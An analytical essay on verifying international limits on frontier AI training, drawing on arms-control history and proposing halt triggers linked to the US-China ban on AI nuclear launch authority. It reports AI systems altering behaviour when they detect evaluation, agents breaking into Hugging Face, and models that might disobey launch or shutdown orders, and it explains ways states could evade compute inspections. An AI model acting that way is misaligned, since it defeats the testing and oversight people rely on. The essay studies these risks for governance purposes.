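A sensible cheat would choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, the cheat would hide a data centre, and inspectors would catch that cheat only 30% of the time.

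AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes finding hidden clusters by making the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records, subtracting the chips at declared sites from the total, and using satellite images and electricity data to look for the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras at the declared sites immediately if governments let them in.

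The draft halt agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations, the threshold at which the draft requires approval, and about five years to reach its absolute limit of 10²⁴.

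After finding a data centre, inspectors still need to learn what its chips are doing, and one way is to repeat part of the work. The company records its code, its data and copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors choose a few intervals at random, rerun them on a small secure cluster that both countries trust, and check whether they get the same model. They then add up the operations in all the declared work and compare the total with what the site could have done, using power meters to estimate how heavily the chips were used.

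This accounting has to be precise. A site with 100,000 chips working at the same speed performs about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If their estimate is off by 10%, inspectors might miss 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about 30 times the limit in the draft agreement.

Inspectors could also tap the cables between chips to detect pretraining, because chips constantly exchange large updates to the model during pretraining, while a model answering customers mostly sends and receives text. Third, the chips themselves could run only approved system software and keep a signed log of their work. Related features let an inspector test a model without seeing its parameters, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried some of them in a pilot with Anthropic. The weakness of relying on chips is that American and Chinese inspectors would have to trust manufacturers in each other's country.

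Finally, hundreds of employees may know about a large run. Inspectors can interview them, protect whistleblowers and use ordinary intelligence gathering. Baker and colleagues think these methods could provide some assurance with little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work if staff are loyal. It will probably remain possible to circumvent the methods that rely on chips, taps and sensors until engineers have done much more research and testing.

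The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years with a serious effort. An earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), also reached a cautiously optimistic conclusion, because the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, although weaker early versions did. In 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, still recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, so most of the work seems to remain undone.

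### What would slip through

Hidden chips are a serious problem even if inspectors find nearly all of them. The blog post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that intelligence agencies have historically counted concealed assets such as tanks and warheads with a median error of about 15%. It estimates that Google had computing power equal to about 3 million H100s in late 2025. A country with that much computing power that hid 5% of it would be hiding the equivalent of 150,000 H100s, not far from the scale of a frontier training run earlier that year. Chips may be easier to count than warheads because so few companies make them, but that helps less with chips sold before anyone kept proper records.

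A developer could also spread a training run across several sites. Baker and colleagues would count all the chips one organisation controls as a single cluster, wherever they are. Inspection gets harder if the chips belong to different companies in different countries, because inspectors must combine many sets of records and decide who is responsible.

Another reason reinforcement learning is hard to detect is that much of the computing consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use. Checks that rely on the heavy traffic of pretraining may therefore miss it. The blog post's author at first doubted that governments could introduce strong enough checks at short notice, but later decided that some were probably workable.

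Better algorithms weaken the limit even if everyone complies. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the draft agreement's limit. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a developer could legally train an equally capable model after two years. The draft's restrictions on research might slow this, but inspectors would then have to check small experiments as well as large data centres. Baker and colleagues doubt that limits on computing can hold back any particular ability forever. They see verification as a way to keep watch on the most advanced models while governments prepare defences.

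Inspectors inside the companies could catch much of this. AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work on site with access to each company's messages, code and computing logs. They could see what a reinforcement learning run was meant to teach and measure how much the model improved. The technology for this already exists, but each country would have to open its most valuable companies to its main rival.

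### Enough openness, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why countries so often pay for arms races when an agreement could leave both sides better off. They argue that fear of cheating cannot be the full explanation, because a country could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. But that access would also show inspectors how to win a war against their host, and this danger is central to the theory.

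In their model, one state could arm in secret, and the other rewards it for not doing so. The first state will keep its promise if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt. S is the reward the cheating state would lose, G is what it would gain from new weapons compared with being punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

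With invented values of δ = 1, S = 5, G = 30 and k = 0.5, a 10% chance of success means that monitoring must catch at least 44% of attempts. If that chance rises to 15% and nothing else changes, the minimum rises to 76%. A country that can cheat quickly therefore has to accept closer inspection. But at some level of openness, the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. No deal is possible if adequate monitoring requires more openness than that.

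Coe and Vaynman test this on three sets of cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the inspections to overthrow it. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without entering the other's territory. The theory fits these cases well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and other obstacles to arms control were also present.

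One of their examples is close to the choice between a launch ban and a training halt. Countries could ban the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, or they could allow production and ban turning the material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Turning the material into weapons is a small, quick job that could happen on many military bases, so banning it requires more intrusive inspections in places with more secrets. Frontier training resembles production, and giving a machine launch authority resembles turning the material into weapons, only faster. Cheating would also be harder to notice than in the model, where a state that succeeds in arming is found out immediately.

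Verifying the launch ban would almost certainly require more inspection than either side could safely allow. Inspectors would need nearly constant access, and what they saw could help their government destroy or deceive the other side's nuclear command. It is less clear whether a training halt would have the same problem. American frontier laboratories are private companies, but their data centres may also serve the military and intelligence agencies. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for secretive states than for open ones, which suggests that China would find the same inspections harder to accept.

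In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that better monitoring technology could make this worse. AI could combine a seemingly harmless record of how busy a data centre was with satellite images and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's schedule. An inspected country that fears this releases less data, which makes the other country less certain. The other country then demands more access, and the first country's fear grows. Daley wants monitoring that shows whether a country is complying and reveals as little else as possible, but he acknowledges that nobody has shown it would work against a hostile state.

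Deciding how much certainty is enough is also a political judgement. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that no technical expert had arrived at either number. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

AI Frontiers answers the worry about secrets by arguing that AI companies cannot keep them anyway, because staff change jobs and foreign agencies can bribe employees or break into networks. If inspectors would learn nothing that spies do not already know, transparency does not conflict with security, and in Coe and Vaynman's model a deal is always possible. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest that the companies do not act as if their secrets were already lost.

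### Telling one use from another

With Tristan Volpe, Vaynman has also studied how the overlap between military and civilian technology affects arms control, and Daley applies their work to AI. Vaynman and Volpe ask how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, but closer inspection reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

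Missiles in silos are easy to recognise and have few other uses. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so its purpose is hard to determine, and inspecting the factory around it may expose trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and found that arms control had nearly always failed when both problems were severe. The exception was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing system of verification.

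They expect military AI to belong to this worst group. A data centre could train a chatbot one month and a model for analysing intercepted messages the next, and look the same from outside. A halt on every training run above a certain size avoids part of the problem, because military and civilian runs would both have to stop and inspectors would only need to tell training from ordinary use. The problem would return if the agreement exempted, for example, medical research, or applied only to military AI, because a government could then relabel a run or move it to a civilian company. Inspections under a general halt would still expose the many other things data centres do.

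To check compliance with the launch ban, inspectors would have to tell whether a military program was advising a leader or deciding for one, and the same program could do either. Civilian uses hardly matter here. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that countries that cannot verify limits on a technology should regulate behaviour instead, and accept that they may only be able to respond after the damage is done. The launch ban already regulates behaviour, but the behaviour most likely to reveal a breach is a nuclear launch.

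### Whether the launch ban needs checking

Washington and Beijing have agreed not to give AI authority over nuclear launches, but neither can check whether the other complies. They have not agreed on a rule for halting frontier AI training, which they could partly check. The lack of verification would do no harm to the launch ban if both governments wanted to comply anyway. Coe and Vaynman set that case aside at the start, because a state that would not arm even without an agreement does not need monitoring.

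The assumption is plausible on an ordinary day, since few leaders would want to hand over such a decision. It is weaker in a crisis, when a government might fear losing its leaders within minutes, as Soviet planners did. Automation would also become more tempting if military AI pushed a nuclear-armed state towards launching on warning, or if AI-guided conventional weapons threatened its command systems, and SIPRI warns that both could happen.

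A government could also break the rule by accident. Kimball warns that where nuclear and conventional systems are integrated, misconfigured software meant mainly for conventional operations could cause a nuclear launch. Each government has its own reasons to look for such faults, but neither can tell how thoroughly the other has looked.

Officials also don't always describe the rule in the same way. American officers quoted in The War Zone's *This is how the military wants AI to help control America's nuclear arsenal* said that a machine alone would never decide to use nuclear weapons, but also that humans would be in "or at least on the loop". Having humans only on the loop would fall short of the launch ban. The officers may have been speaking loosely, but a Chinese analyst would have no way to find out.

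The objection is therefore right that the launch ban can last without inspections, as long as neither government sees much to gain by breaking it. But a country that secretly kept training during a halt might gain a large lead in a technology that both consider decisive. Even decades of apparent compliance with the launch ban would give neither government much reason to trust the other to keep to a training halt without inspections.

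## When bans on using a weapon led to bans on developing it

Negotiators who hoped to turn the launch ban into a training halt would have one good precedent. In 1925, governments promised not to use chemical or biological weapons in war, but kept the right to make them. They later banned the development of biological weapons in 1972 and of chemical weapons in 1993. Other promises to restrict a weapon's use have lasted for decades without leading the major powers to limit its development.

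### How the 1925 conference arrived at a use ban

The conference met in Geneva to regulate the arms trade, and the American delegation began by proposing a ban on exporting poison gas intended for war. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) traces how this proposal became a ban on use. Many of the chemicals had ordinary industrial uses, and the delegates had no good way to tell civilian orders from military ones. Countries without a chemical industry complained that an export ban would leave them defenceless against neighbours that had one. Several delegations also worried about Russia, which was absent and would probably reject limits.

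The conference's military committee agreed almost unanimously that a trade ban was worth little unless everyone renounced gas warfare. The delegates had no mandate to negotiate disarmament, so they settled for a one-page protocol against using gas, with wording from a 1922 treaty that never came into force. Poland insisted on adding bacteriological warfare, partly because an enemy could produce germs cheaply and in complete secrecy.

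Governments therefore chose to restrict use after restricting supply had proved too difficult. Limits on development had failed even earlier. In 1920, military advisers to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, reported that restricting production in peacetime would not stop armies from using gas in war, and that banning laboratory research was out of the question. Only defeated countries had to accept restrictions beyond use. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make, import or possess chemical weapons, but German troops exercised with them at a Soviet test site in the 1920s, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016).

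The protocol binds its parties only towards one another. Many governments added a reservation that they would no longer be bound towards any country whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, concludes that this made the protocol a no-first-use agreement. The protocol has no means of verification, and it does not ban developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons.

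Countries that reserved the right to retaliate with gas needed a supply of it, so the protocol gave their armies a justification for continuing to develop it. The Soviet military leadership secretly ordered a biological weapons programme in 1928, the year the protocol came into force. In 1938, the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that the Soviet Union still adhered to the ban but was "fully prepared" to use such weapons if its enemies did. His superiors thought the announcement indiscreet, but his position was consistent with the protocol.

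### The biological weapons treaty

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme, and the military destroyed its stocks over the next few years. One reason officials gave was that the weapons had little military use. The weapons did work, and *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, points out that Nixon cancelled it just as 25 years of effort had come to fruition. They probably had little use because they added little to the power of a country that already had thousands of nuclear warheads.

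Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Negotiators had always handled them together with chemical weapons, which armies were less willing to give up. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then worked out the final text with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer the weapons. The British draft would have banned research too, but the superpowers removed that clause, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The treaty has no inspectors. It now has 189 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

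The 1925 ban helped to make this possible, but its role is easily overstated. The United States signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until January 1975, on the same day as the biological treaty. It was therefore not yet a party to the use ban when its decision opened the way to the development ban.

The Soviet Union began to cheat almost immediately. Leitenberg writes that its leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the treaty. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities. Seven or eight reserve factories could together have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, did part of the work. Western governments learned the details only when a laboratory director defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the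 programme in 1992.

Distrust was one motive. Nixon had let the press watch the destruction of American weapons, and in August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. The Soviet health minister, who led the delegation, complained that the visit was superficial. Security officers went on telling Soviet weapons scientists that the United States still had an offensive programme. Until 1971, the FBI and the US Army had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of such a programme. Leitenberg found nothing in the available Soviet documents to show whether these reports affected the decision.

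Zilinskas also describes a largely domestic motive. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and leading scientists stressed the military promise of genetic engineering to get money for it. Some defence officials thought, much as the Americans did, that a nuclear power didn't need biological weapons, but they lost the argument. The government then issued two orders, a secret one in 1971 for military biotechnology and another in 1974 for medicine, farming and industry. An outsider who saw a new laboratory would have had trouble telling which order it served.

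### Judging an item by its purpose

The drafters of the 1972 treaty could not ban germs altogether, because doctors need them to make vaccines. They instead banned biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, according to UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*, a page from a UN regional disarmament centre. A laboratory may grow a few grams of anthrax to test a vaccine, but it could not justify growing a ton for that purpose.

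The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but the rule allows factories to keep using it to make plastics. The rule also covers poisons nobody has invented yet, which a list of banned substances would miss.

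Zanders traces the criterion to the League's technical committees, which took up the questions that the 1925 conference could not answer. The criterion made it possible to ban development without closing the chemical industry, but it also made the ban harder to enforce, because one cannot tell an owner's purpose from equipment such as a fermenter.

### Chemical weapons, 1993

A ban on developing chemical weapons took another 21 years, although the superpowers did not value them very highly either. Zilinskas quotes Danilevich, a Soviet general who worked on military planning, as saying that nuclear weapons had reduced chemical weapons to a secondary means of war. But the Soviet Union would not concede superiority in them to the United States, so it matched every American type and accumulated thousands of tons.

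Iraq used gas extensively in its war with Iran in the 1980s, which showed that the ban on use needed strengthening. In 1987, UN members drew on the Geneva Protocol to give the Secretary-General a procedure for investigating alleged attacks. Then the Cold War ended, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Its inspectors visit civilian chemical plants as well as military sites. Members also promise never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", so they can no longer claim a right to retaliate with them, and most governments have withdrawn their reservations to the Geneva Protocol. By 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. They could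 not rule out undeclared stockpiles, and Syria, for example, had left parts of its programme out of its declaration.

### Sixty-two years of no first use

From the start, China developed nuclear weapons while promising to limit their use. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, the Chinese Government (1964) declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. In the same statement, it defended the bomb as a way to break the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the pledge in 2024 and recalled that China had proposed a no-first-use treaty in 1994. The other nuclear powers never took it up.

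China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first has not capped its arsenal. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the arsenal grew from about 600 warheads in January 2025 to 620 a year later, and they expect it to keep growing. China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, though far fewer warheads. For decades, China kept its arsenal small, as one might expect of a country that planned only to retaliate. When its leaders decided they needed more weapons, they could expand the arsenal without changing the pledge.

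A country can promise not to use nuclear weapons first and still build a larger arsenal. It needs enough missiles for some to survive an attack and be used in retaliation, and if its enemy's weapons improve, it can argue for more. Kristensen and Korda think China's recent deployments, together with its new early-warning system, are meant to strengthen its ability to strike back. The Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982, but its stockpile kept growing for several years, and Russia dropped the promise in 1993.

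The launch ban resembles these pledges more than the Geneva Protocol because it is a political promise about how governments will order the use of weapons they intend to keep. Its advantage over the pledges is that it creates no reason to develop the system it forbids. A government that promises only to retaliate still needs nuclear weapons, but one that promises not to automate launches does not need an automated launcher in reserve.

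### Blinding lasers

Governments outlawed blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle, which makes them a close parallel to AI launch authority. Sweden and Switzerland first proposed a ban in 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. By 1995, a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was about to buy one mounted on a rifle. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes how these products helped persuade governments that the problem was real.

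The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, as their only combat function or as one of several. It also bans transferring them to anyone, but it does not ban researching or producing them, and it permits blinding as a side effect of other military lasers. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the United States called them "absolutely vital". Britain feared that a stricter text would force its soldiers to limit the normal use of their equipment.

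Ten countries wanted to ban production as well. Four countries objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it, and the chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. Supporters recorded their wish to revisit the question at a later conference. Thirty-one years later, the protocol still covers only use and transfer.

Even so, the use ban affected development. In October 1995, the Pentagon ordered the army to stop its rifle-mounted laser programme, although the protocol did not require this. Companies have little reason to design a weapon that armies are forbidden to use and so are unlikely to buy. A use ban has this effect on a product with one customer and one purpose. The launch ban could likewise discourage a contractor from building an automatic launch system. It would hardly discourage a company from training a frontier model, because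 the company never had a customer for that use.

The negotiators also had to define blindness, and they settled on visual acuity below 20/200, meaning that a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. A leading eye specialist had told them that this measure did not suit laser injuries, which destroy parts of the retina instead of blurring the whole image. Several delegations still insisted on a number to establish whether anyone had broken the rule, and no other internationally recognised scale existed. The negotiators added a description in words to make up for the measure's shortcomings. A similar compromise might be possible for a trigger to halt AI training, but the eye chart at least gave every country the same result, and no measure of AI capability yet does that.

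### Limiting nuclear tests directly

The nuclear test bans limited development from the beginning. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had not promised to refrain from using nuclear weapons, and did not do so then. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and each government could detect most forbidden tests from outside the others' territory.

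The treaty made the air cleaner but did little to slow the development of warheads. Testing moved underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. In 1974, the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, which gave them the kind of indicator and threshold that a halt trigger needs. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because American analysts had overestimated the size of the explosions. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, and the analysts did not correct for this at first.

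The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. A global network of instruments monitors for them, but the treaty has not come into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Both had finished large test programmes before they signed, and the United States could maintain its warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. The ban would be a greater constraint on a country that had tested little.

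For AI, the test bans are probably a better model than the Geneva Protocol. A nuclear test is a large event in developing a weapon, and governments can limit tests without first agreeing on when they would use the weapon. A frontier training run is also a large event that outsiders have some chance of detecting. But the test bans did not start from a rule about use, so the launch ban adds nothing to a case for training limits based on them.

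### What made conversion possible

| Case | What governments first banned | Years until a development ban | How it was checked | Military value given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Use, 1925 | 47 | No inspections | Low for nuclear powers, though Soviet leaders disagreed |
| Chemical weapons | Use, 1925 | 68 | International inspectors from 1997 | Modest, but each superpower matched the other |
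| China's nuclear pledge | First use, 1964 | None after 62 | No checks | The option of striking first |
| Blinding lasers | Use and transfer, 1995 | None after 31 | No checks | Little, since other military lasers stayed legal |
| Partial test ban | Tests outside the underground, 1963 | None needed: it limits development | Each country's own sensors | Little, since testing continued underground |
| Comprehensive test ban | All nuclear explosions, 1996 | None needed: it limits development | Global sensors, with inspections once in force | New warhead designs, mainly for countries with few tests |

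The bans on developing chemical and biological weapons both grew out of the same protocol, so they are weak evidence for a general theory. They share some features that the other cases lack. By the time governments adopted them, the leading military powers thought they could do without these weapons because they had nuclear ones. China has never thought it could do without its nuclear arsenal. But a weapon's low value was not enough by itself to lead to a ban on developing it. Governments declined to ban the production of blinding lasers, which mattered less than either chemical or biological weapons.

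Leading powers also acted before the treaties were ready. The United States gave up its biological weapons without asking for anything in return, which made the British proposal credible but did not convince Moscow. With chemical weapons, the two superpowers acted together in 1990. In both cases, negotiators had a definition that let civilian industry continue. Without it, the chemical companies and their governments would surely have resisted.

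Verification was not a condition for reaching agreement, since governments concluded the biological weapons treaty without it. But the Soviet biological weapons programme then ran for nearly two decades before a defector exposed it, whereas inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty have overseen the destruction of entire arsenals. The four countries that blocked a ban on producing lasers would therefore have been right to expect problems with an unverified ban.

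The change came much faster for anti-personnel landmines. A 1980 protocol restricted how armies could use them, and a 1997 treaty banned developing and producing them as well. Armies still valued mines, so restrictions on use can lead to a ban on development without every condition above being met. But the United States and China never joined the 1997 treaty, and an agreement to halt training would be close to useless without them.

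### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The launch ban that Biden and Xi agreed to at Lima may still prove more useful than its wording suggests, as the Geneva Protocol did, and their successors may extend it. Zanders argues that the protocol laid the foundations for the later treaties by making chemical and biological warfare illegitimate. Questions the delegates could not settle in 1925 led to the purpose-based rule, and a clause Poland added at the last minute kept biological weapons on the agenda for half a century. The protocol also gave the UN a legal basis for investigating gas attacks. Few people in 1925 could have foreseen these effects.

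The Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas, and the Chemical Weapons Convention later banned making it for war. The corresponding step after a ban on AI launch authority would be to forbid governments to build or test systems that can order a nuclear launch by themselves. This would be a real development ban, and perhaps a valuable one, but it would apply to the equipment and procedures of nuclear command and would not limit frontier training.

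Frontier training also serves mostly civilian ends. Companies sell these models to programmers, scientists, offices and the general public, and armed forces are one customer among many. The chemical industry was largely civilian too, so this alone does not rule out a treaty. But the Chemical Weapons Convention let chemical companies keep making nearly everything they sold and mainly required them to accept inspectors, whereas a training halt would stop AI companies from making their main product. The earlier bans were acceptable because their purpose-based rule exempted civilian work, and the same exemption would cover most frontier training.

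Negotiators could define a blinding laser by what it was designed to do. A frontier model is harder to define this way, because the same training run can give it the ability to repair software and to plan an attack on a network. Almost no frontier model would count as "specifically designed" for military use under the laser protocol's wording. Governments would have to limit training based on what a model might be able to do, and none of these development bans did that for a technology in such wide civilian use.

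The military value is also different. Nixon gave up a weapon that his generals could replace with a more powerful one, but Washington and Beijing both regard advanced AI as a source of power in its own right, and neither has a substitute for it. They also have less time. If the 2024 launch ban led to a development ban as slowly as the Geneva Protocol did for biological weapons, the new treaty would take 47 years and arrive in 2071.

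## Ways to derive a training condition from the launch ban

Negotiators could try to shorten that wait by writing a training rule that, like the launch ban, protects human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. At least five such rules are possible. Neither government has proposed any, so the table shows what seems the most workable version of each part of each halt trigger.

| Rule | Indicator | Threshold | Measurement | Judge | Scope | Resumption |
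|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is for | Any system meant to order a launch | Contracts, specifications, training data | Each government, for its own forces | The launch project | None, since the ban is permanent |
| Break-in | Success rate against nuclear command networks | Close to zero | Attacks on isolated mock networks | Joint technical panel | All frontier training | When the networks can withstand such models |
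| Crisis behaviour | Share of simulated crises in which a model escalates or disobeys | A few per cent | Secret war games | Joint test team | Frontier training, except to correct the fault | When a retrained model passes new games |
| Lost control | Incidents in which AI escapes its limits | An agreed severity | Monitoring logs and incident reports | Joint panel | All frontier training | When developers have found and fixed the cause |
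| Proof of control | Evidence that humans could keep control | An agreed standard of proof | Review of the developer's evidence | Independent reviewers | Each run above a set size | When the evidence is good enough |

### Banning training for launch decisions

The purpose rule is a development ban that would forbid governments to train an AI system, or pay anyone else to train one, to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. If a contractor collected warning data from old exercises, labeled each case "launch" or "wait", and trained a model to give the right answer, the contractor would break the rule before anyone connected the model to a missile.

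A training condition could depend on the purpose of the run, since a government that orders a launch system probably means to use it. This contradicts the earlier premise that no property of a training run indicates whether launch authority will be delegated to AI. Inspectors could look for evidence of purpose in the paperwork and the data, much as the chemical weapons treaty judges a poison by what its owner intends. But that treaty also considers quantities, which would not help here because a military needs only one copy of a model. The contractor could also claim to be training an adviser, and the model's output would be the same whether it went to an officer's screen or straight to the transmitter.

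The training itself could be tiny. Adapting a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with ten million tokens of military examples would take about

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

which is the equivalent of 17 hours on a single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. It is less than a millionth of Meta's original training run, and about 400 times below the level at which even the draft halt agreement by Scher and colleagues would require approval. A government might not need to train anything at all. Current models follow written instructions, so an officer could paste the country's nuclear doctrine into the prompt.

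The rule may still be worth adopting, because it would make a breach illegal earlier and give contractors a reason to refuse the work. But it is too narrow to serve as a halt trigger, because it would stop only the launch project. Companies would go on training frontier models, including any model that the government later misused.

### Halting when models can break into nuclear command

A model could also end human control of a launch without any government's permission. Under the break-in rule, both countries would stop frontier training once any model could break into a nuclear command network or corrupt the data that reaches a leader. The premise that a government can cure a breach by disconnecting the system does not apply to this rule, because every other copy of the model would keep the same ability.

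The Lima statement gives this rule little support. It arguably requires each government to guard its own launch network, but it does not require an American company to stop training a model that might threaten a Chinese network.

There is evidence for this danger. In April 2026, Axios reported Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude Mythos model had found and exploited flaws that went undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. In August, OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason.

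OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. OpenAI then required the strictest isolation for all work involving Astra. Training and tests that already met the new standard continued, while many others waited until engineers had moved them to safer environments. OpenAI therefore chose mainly to contain the model rather than stop all training, even though it thought the model might have crossed its highest hacking threshold. That threshold also concerns hacking in general. A nuclear command network is probably a harder target than most, so the parties would need a separate test for it.

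Testing this safely would be difficult. The two countries could share a generic mock network, but success against it would be weak evidence about a real one. A faithful copy of the American system would give better evidence, but it would also be a guide to attacking the United States, so only Americans could run it, and they would need access to Chinese models. Even an honest result could be dangerous. If Washington announced that a Chinese model had broken into its replica, Beijing would learn that an attack might work. Washington could also invent such a result to stop Chinese training, and Beijing could not check it without seeing the replica.

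A test could easily miss a rare success, too. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of breaking in on each independent attempt. A test of 100 attempts would see no success about 90% of the time, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would get in with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Testers would need to see about 3,000 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 0.1%. Copies of a model that share what they learn would probably succeed more often than that, because their attempts would not be independent.

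The indicator also depends on the target network. If engineers repaired the network, the model's score would fall without any change in its training, and most officials would surely prefer to try that first. They would also want good models to help with the repairs, but a halt would leave defenders with the tools they already had. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work before long, including defence against other models.

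Both governments would also be reluctant to give up the skill, which is as useful for spying on a rival as for protecting their own networks. A military that secretly had a model above the threshold might even welcome the rule, since the halt would keep its rivals below the threshold. The break-in rule does provide a trigger for halting training, and it addresses a real route to an unauthorised launch, but the parties would have to agree to measure one of the abilities they most want to hide.

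### Halting on behaviour in simulated crises

The crisis behaviour rule would stop training when models in war games escalated too readily or ignored human orders. The second fault is much closer to what the launch ban is meant to prevent, because a model that launches after its supervisor has forbidden it takes the decision away from a human. A model that recommends a nuclear strike when a commander asks for advice may be reckless, but the commander still decides.

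Escalation rates do not weaken any of the four premises, because they indicate how dangerous delegation would be, not whether it has happened. Disobedience does somewhat weaken the idea that removing the model cures a breach, because a model that ignores an order not to launch might also ignore an order to shut down.

Both countries would find it hard to agree on a number for either indicator, because launch rates in war games change so much with the wording and even the language of the prompt. Test results also depend on the software around the model. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during a hacking test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model, with the same parameters, ran with the instructions and software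 that ChatGPT customers get. A treaty that tested the bare model might therefore halt training everywhere, even though the finished product might pass the same test.

A developer whose model failed would want to retrain it, and a strict halt would forbid that. OpenAI's response to the July incident included new reinforcement learning tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and graders that reward them for stopping safely when a task is impossible. The parties could exempt corrective training from the halt, but they would struggle to define it. Training a model to follow orders more reliably also makes it a better product, so a developer could describe much of its ordinary training as correction.

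Retraining can also teach a model to pass the test without curing the fault. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, collect evidence that AI systems can change their behaviour when they detect that someone is evaluating them. Imagine that retraining really fixes half of all disobedient models, and that the other half merely learn to recognise the war game and pass it 90% of the time. The chance that a model which passes is really fixed is then

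0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%

which is barely better than the 50% the testers started with. If they could devise unfamiliar games that only 20% of the unfixed models passed, the figure would rise to 83%. The test team would therefore have to keep inventing games, and could never publish the old ones.

If retraining works, most of these failures do not require a halt, and keeping the model out of military use until it passes testing would be enough. A general halt makes sense only if developers repeatedly fail to correct disobedience or cannot tell whether they have corrected it, and by then the problem extends beyond nuclear crises.

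### Halting when humans lose control of AI

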